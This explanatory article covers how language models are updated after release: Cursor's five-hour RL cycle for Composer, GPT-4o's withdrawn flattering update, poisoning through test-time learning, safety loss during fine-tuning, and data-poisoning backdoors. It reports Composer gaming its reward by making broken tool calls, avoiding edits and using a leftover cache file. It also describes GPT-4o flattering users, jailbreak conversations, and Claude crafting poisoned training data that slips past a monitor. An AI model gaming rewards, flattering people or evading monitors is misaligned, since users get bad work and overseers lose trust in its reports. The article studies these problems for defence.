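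Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, applied continued pretraining to six models from three families, with one to eight billion parameters. They used only web pages collected after each model's cut-off, and tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about the news. Scores on events after the cut-off improved for five of the six, by 0.043 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Results on 13 general tests hardly changed.

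Scores on older events also rose, although the team did not deliberately add old text. Between 60% and 70% of the web addresses in a new collection had appeared in earlier ones, so the new data already contained a form of replay. This makes real updates easier than many laboratory tests of forgetting, which use entirely new material each time.

The gains were largest in models originally trained on little text for their size. OLMo2-7B gained 0.09, while Meta's Llama models, which were trained on far more text, gained less or nothing. This fits what Marek and colleagues found in a heavily trained small model.

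Many individual answers also changed in ways the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about events after the cut-off, OLMo2-7B got 25% right that it had previously got wrong, and 13% wrong that it had previously got right. Some of this is luck, since a model that guesses twice will often change its answer. But a company that relies on particular answers would need to retest them even after an update that improved the average.

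The training took little computing. The better of the two training sets had six billion tokens, about 0.04% of the roughly 15 trillion used in the original training of Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the gain came in the first third of the run. However, Öncel and colleagues tried up to nine learning rates for each model and reported the best, so a developer would also need computing for those trials. The rate at which models learned the most facts differed about tenfold from the rate that best preserved general ability.

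Training data also contains outdated answers. A model trained on many pages that name Maduro as president and a few that name a successor has to learn which is current. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) addressed this by briefly training Gemma-2-9B on each person's records in chronological order. When a question gave no date, the share of answers that matched the latest facts rose from 42% to 98%. Later updates also needed 1.8 times fewer steps than after training on the same records in random order.

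### The cost of a new model

Developers rarely publish what their most capable models cost to train, so the available figures are estimates. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the chips and energy for GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. It found that this cost had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 for the most expensive models, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

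If the 0.04% from the Llama update also applied to a $1 billion model, the computing for an update would cost about $400,000. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published such a test at that scale. But it suggests that companies spend a billion dollars on a new model mainly to gain new abilities, and that more recent knowledge comes with them.

A new model also creates work for its users. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On a set of programming problems, the share of answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put extra formatting marks around its code. The fault was easy to repair, but a company whose software ran the code automatically had to find it first.

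Every customer that switches to a new model has to repeat its own tests and often rewrite prompts tuned to the old one. A bank or hospital may also need a new internal approval. Customers cannot always postpone this work, because providers withdraw old versions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints.

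These costs don't appear in comparisons of training methods, and they favour infrequent releases, with search covering the months in between.

### Stale weights and stale records

Search and retraining both depend on current facts being available somewhere the system can reach. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. At least 123 children died, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review.

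According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the same US coverage, investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. The US military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed and recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

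The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, relied too heavily on Maven, Palantir's AI-supported targeting system, and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Outlook India (2026) reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* that Palantir has also said there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

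No public document settles the question. The Pentagon's inquiry into the Iran school strike began in March. Its results were still unpublished in July, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post), which cited a CNN report. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

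If the reported account is right, the outdated information was in a database, not in a model's weights. Retraining Maven the night before the strike would have left the entry unchanged, and a search of the main database would have returned the same wrong classification. The correction had existed for about seven years, but it needed to be added to the record that planners used. Someone also had to be responsible for comparing that record with recent pictures before anyone approved the target.

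## A coding model retrained every five hours

Most developers replace a language model every few months, partly because they and their customers have to test each new version. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, said it was training its own coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours.

Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code when a programmer types a request such as "fix this error". Cursor trains it largely by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries actions and a training program makes the ones that earn a higher score, or reward, more likely. Much of this training takes place in simulated sessions on copies of software projects.

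In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor also wanted to train on real sessions because it can closely simulate a programmer's computer but not the programmer, who may give vague instructions or change their mind. The resulting distribution shift exists from a model's first day of use, even without a lockdown or price slump.

### From a user's reaction to a new version

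In each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor turns billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards and uses them to update all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and deploys it if the results show no significant decline. The next cycle uses responses to that version.

The main test is CursorBench, a set of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, but the request describing it is only 390 characters long. Cursor also tests how a model handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question. Jackson and colleagues don't specify which of these tests run in every cycle.

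Cursor has not published the formula for Composer's rewards. It has given a simplified one for Tab, the smaller autocomplete model on which it first used this method. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the example gives 0.75 points for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and zero for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

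0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and users benefited by seeing fewer unwanted ones.

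### Why each version needs its own data

The training program relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem. It gives the direction in which to change the weights θ so that the average reward J rises:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>(a|s)].

Here s is the situation, a is the action the model took, R is the reward and π<sub>θ</sub>(a|s) is the model's probability of taking that action in that situation. Each action becomes more likely in proportion to its reward, or less likely if the reward is negative. But E is an average over the actions of the model with its current weights, so once the weights change, sessions recorded with the old version no longer give the right average.

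Suppose one version of Composer answers 40% of vague requests with a sweeping rewrite, and most users dislike this. An update lowers the share to 5%, which is about right because some users do want a rewrite. If training continues on sessions from the old version, where 40% of vague requests led to a rewrite, it will keep lowering the probability until users who want a rewrite can't get one.

Training data is "on-policy" when it comes from the version of the model being trained. The main technical reason for Cursor's short retraining cycle is that it keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Releasing a Tab checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The same steps take longer for Composer, although its users usually respond to a suggested edit within an hour.

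This requirement leaves chips idle for long periods, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In simulated training, Cursor avoids most of this idle time by updating the model while it practises, although this means training on slightly outdated data.

### Why the signal is noisy

A user may complain because Composer made a mistake, the task was nearly impossible or the user asked for the wrong thing. Simulation makes it easier to tell these causes apart. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that helped Cursor run the model during training, told Sequoia Capital that in simulation a model can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times. If four of 16 attempts succeed, the training program can compare each attempt with the 25% average for that task. A success then counts as +0.75 and a failure as only −0.25,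 because most attempts at the task fail.

A real user gives Composer one attempt at each task, so failing a very hard task looks the same as failing an easy one. These differences in difficulty average out only over many sessions, and Cursor needs four times as many sessions to halve the noise they cause.

Long sessions add a second kind of noise. A session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and as Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out, a reward for the whole session shows that something went wrong but not reliably where. If Composer calls a nonexistent tool and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the error hardly affects the reward.

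Mistakes also do more harm in live training, because a bad update disrupts somebody's work, whereas a failed simulation wastes some computing time. Cassano added that Cursor can't use live feedback to build a model from scratch, since nobody would use a bad model long enough to provide the feedback.

### The trial and the missing figures

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users at the same time. The test ran in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user.

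| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Jackson and colleagues don't report the margin of error, the number of users or the length of the trial. They also don't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points, or how they identified dissatisfied messages.

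The number of users matters because the effects are small. Suppose 10% of sessions lead to a dissatisfied follow-up and the new version lowers this by 3.13% in relative terms, to 9.69%. Each group would need about 70,000 sessions for the 95% margin of error around the difference to exclude zero. Cursor probably has that many sessions, but readers can't check.

Another weakness of the measures is that a model can improve on them by attempting less. If it makes only safe edits, a larger share of its edits will stay in the code, and if it gives shorter answers, they will arrive sooner. The results would be more convincing if they included the number of edits each version made and the share of tasks users finished.

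Jackson and colleagues also leave out the cost of retraining, including idle chips and the staff who watch for problems. They don't report how often the tests rejected a checkpoint, a figure that would help show what the tests contribute. If the tests rejected none in months of updates, either the updates were very safe or the tests were too weak to find the faults.

Larger, less frequent releases still brought big gains. CursorBench scores rose from 44.2% for Composer 1.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2, which Cursor made by training a model with about a trillion parameters on more code and then on simulated tasks. These scores and the A/B results measure different things, so they don't show which method gives more improvement for its cost.

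### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer's live training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

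To illustrate the incentive, suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of solving a task. A genuine attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call brings no penalty. The broken calls were discarded, so they had no direct effect on Composer's training. But each penalty made genuine attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, the alternatives became more likely, including broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

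The second case was harder to recognise because asking a clarifying question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a question instead. Nothing in the reward ever made a further question worse than a risky edit, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed through monitoring and changed the reward function. Cursor hasn't published the change.

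Tab's reward also gives zero points for doing nothing, which works as intended because an autocomplete tool should show nothing when it has no good suggestion. But a programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug needs the fix, and the same rule lets Composer skip the work without a penalty.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward calculation can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users who need working code will object. They also write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

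That condition is hard to meet, and it failed in both of Cursor's cases. A user whose task ended in a broken tool call probably noticed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the user's objection never reached the training program. Users may also have found the extra questions tiresome, but Cursor found the problem by monitoring the edit rate.

Monitoring also works in simulations. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on simulated tasks that required the model to rebuild a deleted feature. In one task, the model recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing code. Cursor detected both cases with AI monitoring tools, without relying on users.

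User feedback helps correct visible faults, such as code that won't run, but it helps much less with a security hole that an attacker finds a year later or a shortcut that makes the program harder to maintain. The user keeps the edit and doesn't complain, so Composer gets its full reward within the hour. Feedback on these faults takes months or years, as it did for Zillow's purchases, and retraining every five hours only repeats the error more often. Users can also mislead the training on purpose.

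### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that users had liked in tests. OpenAI updated its model far less often than Cursor did, with five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

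OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If quality has only half the weight, the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 6.5, even if nobody meant to reward flattery.

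Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

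The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

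The A/B test failed as a safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training makes a model better at pleasing users, a test of whether users are pleased will show an improvement but won't detect the harm this does. Cursor's trial has a similar weakness, since complaints and surviving edits are probably close to what Composer's rewards measure. CursorBench is a more independent check because it evaluates the work itself. Programmers also have some protection because they can run the code, whereas someone who asks whether to leave a job has no quick way to find out that the answer was flattery.

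Small, frequent updates may each do less harm, and a company that releases several a day can already replace a bad one quickly. But OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to recognise the problem. In that time, a five-hour cycle would have produced nine or ten more versions, each trained on reactions to the one before, and the company would have had to work out which version introduced the fault. Customers and outside evaluators could not test one version thoroughly before the next replaced it, which also makes such a schedule hard to fit into rules written for fixed models.

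OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for flattery. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which takes longer to measure.

### Learning from single attempts: the CLaaS experiment

Cursor has billions of tokens of feedback for each update. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn during use from far less feedback. In each of 100 scenarios, the open model Qwen3-8B had to obey several rules while another model made up to three attempts to get it to break them, adapting after each one. The untrained model kept to its rules 54.3% of the time against one attempt, but only 27.2% against three.

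A program checked every answer and gave it a reward of 1 or 0. The system, called CLaaS, stored the attempts and trained a small LoRA adapter on them while the model continued to work. It then loaded each new version of the adapter into the running model without testing it first. The experiment ran on two H100 chips, one for answering and one for training.

Fallah and colleagues compared three training methods with in-context learning, which adds feedback on earlier attacks to the prompt without changing the weights. The first column of results covers scenarios the model had not yet trained on. The second covers all 100 scenarios at the end, and the third shows how far success on earlier scenarios fell from its peak.

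| Method | New scenarios | All scenarios at the end | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% | – |
| In-context learning | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 |

SDPO's 61.2% success rate on new scenarios, more than twice the untrained model's rate, is a better guide to how the model would handle the next attack than its final success rate. Fallah and colleagues highlight the final rate, which was three times that of in-context learning, but by then the model had trained on every scenario in the test.

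SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation) gets more information from each attempt than a score of 1 or 0. After a failure, a slowly updated copy of the model receives the same request with an explanation of what went wrong. The training program then moves the working model's probabilities towards the copy's. Cursor used a similar method for Composer 2.5. It inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of a mistake and trained the model to respond as if it had seen the hint.

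CLaaS also reused old attempts, which seems to contradict Cursor's preference for fresh data. It corrected for their age by multiplying each example by the ratio

ρ = (probability of the answer now) / (probability when the model gave it).

In the earlier example, the share of sweeping rewrites fell from 40% to 5%, so ρ is 0.05/0.40, or one eighth. The 40 old cases then count as five, which is the right number for the new version. The correction becomes unreliable as the two versions differ more, so the program also limits the influence of very old examples.

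With REINFORCE++, the success rate was 31.2% when the system kept each attempt for one update and 43.9% when it kept each for 25, but training collapsed at 50. SDPO continued to improve up to 50 updates, the longest period in that comparison. Reusing attempts therefore makes sense when they are scarce, as they were here, but Cursor has enough new data to avoid the risk.

The result may not carry over to a product like Composer. A program that checks fixed rules gives a much less noisy reward than a user's mood does. The team chose its settings by testing them on the same kind of task, and it measured forgetting only within that task. A model can also resist attacks by refusing too much, and the experiment didn't test how well the model still served ordinary users.

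### Updates since March 2026

Cursor's later announcements emphasise large training runs and named releases. The company said that Composer 2.5, released in May, came from harder simulated tasks, 25 times as many artificial tasks as before and the new hints. In July Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI on data including trillions of tokens of real interactions between programmers and agents. By then SpaceXAI was buying Cursor for $60 billion, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed in August, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes a long training run and the company's widest pre-release testing so far. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced a larger successor on 21 September.

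Cursor has not announced an end to live updates, but it has described a less direct use of feedback. In a talk that summer, published as AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said the company sorts users' ratings and comments to find a model's weaknesses, then builds tests and training tasks around those weaknesses for the next model. Robinson expected training on those tasks to bring the largest gains in speed. This process takes longer than five hours, but it lets people examine what users' reactions mean before they affect the weights.

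RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* presents an open-source system that copies the direct approach, training a code-completion model on whether users accept its suggestions. The system deploys a new version only if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate, so the test measures the same thing as the reward, as it did with GPT-4o.

The five-hour cycle may be temporary. Cassano said in the spring that Cursor was still trying to shorten it but would later have to lengthen it, because agents were taking on longer tasks. If an agent works alone for six hours, nobody can judge the result in time for a five-hour update. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

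## Poisoned updates and lost safety training

Composer's reward hacks and the flattery that made OpenAI withdraw a GPT-4o update were unintended, but a hostile user can deliberately change a model that learns from its users. A less visible risk is that further training on harmless material, such as medical questions or computer code, can erode what a model learned in safety training, the stage in which its developer teaches it to refuse dangerous requests.

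### Learning from a hostile conversation

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a chat service that uses test-time learning. After answering each message, the service adjusts a small LoRA adapter so that the model better predicts that message's words. The service keeps the adapter between messages and discards it when the session ends. A lawyer who writes in technical terms might get better answers as the conversation goes on. But because the model trains on the user's messages, the user decides what it learns.

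The service never trains on an answer, so it may seem odd that learning to predict questions can change the answers. Both depend on the same adapter. For small updates, the change in the logarithm of an answer's probability is approximately

Σ Δφ<sub>t</sub> · ∇log p(answer),

where Δφ<sub>t</sub> is the change to the adapter after message t, and the gradient ∇ shows how the answer's log-probability responds to each parameter. Suppose the adapter has two parameters, and the updates so far have raised them by 0.2 and 0.1. If the log-probability of some answer rises by 3 per unit of the first parameter and falls by 1 per unit of the second, it has risen by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The answer is now about 1.65 times as likely. Training on a question tends to make a matching answer more likely, which is useful if the question is harmless and dangerous if it isn't.

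The team took 100 harmful goals from a public benchmark and prepared a fixed conversation of 12 user messages for each, which started harmlessly and ended with the harmful request. The adapter learned from the first 11 messages but not from the last. Another AI model scored the final answer from 1 to 10 for how fully it met the request, and a score of 7 or more counted as a successful attack.

Some conversations can lead a model to give a harmful answer even if its weights never change. To isolate the effect of the updates, Feng and colleagues ran every conversation twice with the same user messages and settings, once with learning switched on and once with the adapter frozen. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. For the "ten tries" columns, the team drew ten more answers to the last message and counted a success if any was harmful.

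| Model | One answer, frozen | One answer, learning | Ten tries, frozen | Ten tries, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

Learning raised the success rate by an average of 13 percentage points for a single answer and about 22 points for ten tries. Most of the danger in the two Qwen models existed without any learning. The updates made a larger relative difference to Llama and Gemma, which had resisted most of the conversations when frozen.

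The two versions received the same user messages but wrote their own replies, so part of the difference could come from the conversation text rather than the adapter. The team separated the two effects in Qwen3-8B. Adding the trained adapter raised the single-answer rate from 59% to 66% with the frozen version's conversation, and from 60% to 73% with the learning version's. When the model received only the final request, the adapter raised the single-answer rate from 1% to 8%, and the rate for ten tries from 5% to 35%. The changed parameters therefore do harm on their own, but the rates are much higher when the conversation is included.

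In another control, the model answered the original messages while the adapter trained on different text, which was either harmless, on another topic, or both. Most of the increase disappeared. Single-answer rates stayed within 8 points of the frozen version's, compared with gains of 10 to 16 points in the main test. Some of these differences were increases and others decreases, which suggests rates based on 100 conversations can move by several points for reasons unrelated to the attack. The ten-try gains of 16 to 31 points are stronger evidence. The updates did not consistently make two other published kinds of hostile conversation more effective. These avoid openly harmful messages until the end or throughout.

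These results come from models with at most about eight billion parameters and a service the researchers built themselves. Because the service discards the adapter, an attacker can affect only their own session. Even within that session, the damage was narrow. When the researchers gave each adapted model the final requests from the other 99 conversations, without the preceding conversation, it answered 2.1% of them, compared with 1% for the original model. The study doesn't cover systems like Composer's, in which one user's data can affect the version everyone receives.

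### Checking the messages or the adapter

Feng and colleagues tested two defences. In one, Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, checked each user message separately. It flagged all 100 hostile conversations before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh message. Ending each session at that point would have stopped every attack in the test, including those that worked without the model learning. However, the attackers didn't try to get past the filter, and Feng and colleagues don't report how often it would interrupt an innocent conversation.

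The other defence monitored the adapter for signs of unsafe learning. An existing detector takes 100 harmful requests, each with the beginning of a compliant answer, and measures whether the updates have made those answers more predictable to the model. Its score is the average increase in predictability divided by the standard deviation across the 100 cases. An average of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, for example, give a score of 0.5, below the published alarm threshold of 0.77.

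This detector raised no alarm in any of the 100 attacks on Qwen3-8B, 73 of which succeeded. Each attack changed the model's response mainly to one request, so the detector's reference cases showed no consistent change. A modified version, which scored every update separately and used the highest score, flagged 80% of the attacks but also 81% of 400 ordinary conversations. Raising the threshold to avoid these false alarms made it miss nearly all the attacks.

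### Safety that fades without an attacker

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 ordinary examples of each. They later added finance and science. Their safety score averages three percentages: how many harmful requests the model refuses, how truthful its answers are, and how free they are of social bias.

The table shows the score after each stage for ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with 10% safety examples mixed in, and SafeAnchor, the team's own method.

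| Latest training subject | Ordinary | With safety examples | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

After three ordinary updates, the model's safety score had fallen by 47.8 points. Its average score on medical, legal and programming tasks had risen from 38.2 to 62.7, and its general knowledge score had fallen by only 1.3 points. An operator who tested only the skills the updates were meant to improve would have missed the drop in safety.

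Changing the order of the three subjects made little difference, with final safety scores between 40.5 and 44.9. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score fell slightly more, from 88.7 to 39.2.

SafeAnchor protects the old behaviour by restricting the directions in which training may move the weights. It starts with 500 safety examples, each showing either a refusal of a harmful request or a helpful answer to a harmless one. For each example it calculates the gradient, which shows how the probability of the right response changes with each adapter parameter. On average, only about eight directions per layer, each a combination of parameters, account for 90% of the variation in these gradients.

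During later training, the method removes the part of each update that lies along the protected directions. If the columns of a matrix V are those directions and g is the proposed update, the permitted update is

g − VV<sup>T</sup>g.

Suppose a model has two parameters and its safety depends only on the first. An update of (3, 4) then becomes (0, 4), so the model still learns from the new data, but only through the second parameter. SafeAnchor recalculates the protected directions after each subject because the weights have changed.

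Applied strictly, this step alone kept the safety score at 79.6 after three updates, but the task score was 58.3, compared with 62.7 for ordinary training. Relaxing the step in layers that matter less to safety raised the scores to 82.4 and 60.8. The full method adds two smaller protections. It penalizes changes to the model's responses to the safety examples, and it tests the model on 200 harmful requests after each subject. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original model's, the method briefly retrains the model on the safety examples, which happened only three times in 15 updates.

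The complete method kept 93.2% of the original safety score after three updates, with a task score of 61.4. It made each training step about 18% slower and added roughly 17 minutes of calculation and testing per subject on two A100 chips, a small delay compared with the safety loss it prevented. The built-in test and the final safety score both use prompts from the same public collection, HarmBench, so the score is not fully independent of the method.

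SafeAnchor slows the loss but doesn't stop it. The score still fell by about two points per update. If that rate continued, ten updates would bring it down to about 72. That might be acceptable for a model trained on a new subject every year but not for one updated every week.

### Replaying refusals

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss of safety as a case of catastrophic forgetting and test existing remedies for forgetting in general. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples and then fine-tuned it on one task (school mathematics, film reviews or programming). In a second set of tests, harmful requests with compliant answers made up 10% of the new data, as might happen if a customer uploaded a poisoned dataset to a fine-tuning service.

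The most reliable remedy was dark experience replay (DER). It stores a few hundred of the safety examples, equal to 5% of the size of the new dataset, along with the scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the old and current scores. Suppose the old model gave "Sorry" a score of 9 and "Sure" a score of 2 at the start of a reply to a harmful request. If training moves the scores to 6 and 5, these two tokens add 3² + 3² = 18 to the penalty. The penalty applies even though "Sorry" is still the more likely word, so DER counters the shift before the model stops refusing.

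Another method, learning without forgetting (LwF), runs the new training data through both the old and the current model and penalises differences between their internal summaries of each text. It does not store any safety examples.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered after fine-tuning, so lower is better.

| New training data | Ordinary | DER | LwF |
|---|---|---|---|
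| Mathematics | 66.0% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Programming | 46.4% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, 10% harmful | 76.7% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Film reviews, 10% harmful | 78.3% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Programming, 10% harmful | 86.9% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Training on harmless mathematics weakened the model's refusals nearly as much as training on mathematics with harmful examples, while harmless film reviews had little effect. An operator therefore can't judge the risk of an update by how harmless its subject seems.

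The abstract says that DER outperformed the other methods, but on the poisoned data a different method had the lowest rate of answering harmful requests for each of the three tasks. DER's advantage appeared when harmful examples made up a larger share of the data. At 30%, the model trained on mathematics answered 4.8% of harmful requests with DER and 59.9% with LwF. LwF's results in the table call for caution, because they are identical for clean and poisoned data in all three tasks, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

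DER protected the model but made it less useful. After fine-tuning on the poisoned data, the model with DER refused 9–16% of harmless requests that looked harmful, such as questions that use violent words in an innocent sense. The model with ordinary fine-tuning refused about 1%. With the clean mathematics data, DER lowered the share of problems solved from 24.8% to 22.0%.

DER's results look far better than those from mixing in safety examples in the SafeAnchor tests, where the score still fell to 64.8 after three updates. But Alssum and colleagues measured only one update and counted only answers to harmful requests. The SafeAnchor score also includes truthfulness and bias, which stored refusals don't teach. DER also has the advantage of using the old model's output scores, not just its answers. Nobody has yet shown that DER would keep working over a long series of updates.

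Both studies tested small, old models. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, and none of the models had more than about seven billion parameters. Larger models might have more capacity to learn new tasks without disturbing old behaviour, but Guo and colleagues cite research in which larger models reverted more readily to the behaviour they had before safety training. Neither study shows how well these methods would protect a current model.

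### Is it enough to screen the data?

Hostile messages and poisoned datasets both contain harmful text, so an operator might filter it out before training. Filtering would stop crude attacks, including those in the conversation study. It wouldn't help with mathematics problems, which contain no harmful text, and two experiments from autumn 2026 show that it can also fail against deliberate poisoning.

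*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test of training-data monitors similar to those Anthropic uses in production. The researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for training examples that such a monitor would approve but that would teach a small experimental model to misbehave. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

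The test deliberately favoured the attacker, since an outsider normally couldn't try thousands of drafts against a company's private monitor. Anthropic also has other defences, and it never deployed the resulting models. But the experiment shows that a text passing a monitor is weak evidence about what a model will learn from it, especially if attackers can find out which texts pass.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe a problem that a better monitor wouldn't solve, because a set of examples can be nearly harmless alone but harmful when combined with clean data. In their simplest experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them, but the copy never answered in German.

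The team then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 others, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. It had acquired a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Training longer on the original lists didn't have this effect, and neither did adding unrelated clean data.

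The kiosk example helps explain why. Suppose its records contain ten days of poor sales, all of them rainy Mondays. The owner can't tell whether rain or Monday is the cause, and assumes it's rain because that is more obvious. Then the owner finds records of many rainy Tuesdays and Thursdays with good sales. These records contain nothing about Mondays, but they rule out rain, so Monday must be the cause. In the experiment, the number task corresponds to the rain, the name Michael to Monday and the German answers to the poor sales.

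Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. The share of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n<sub>p</sub> + c/(a + q n<sub>c</sub>)),

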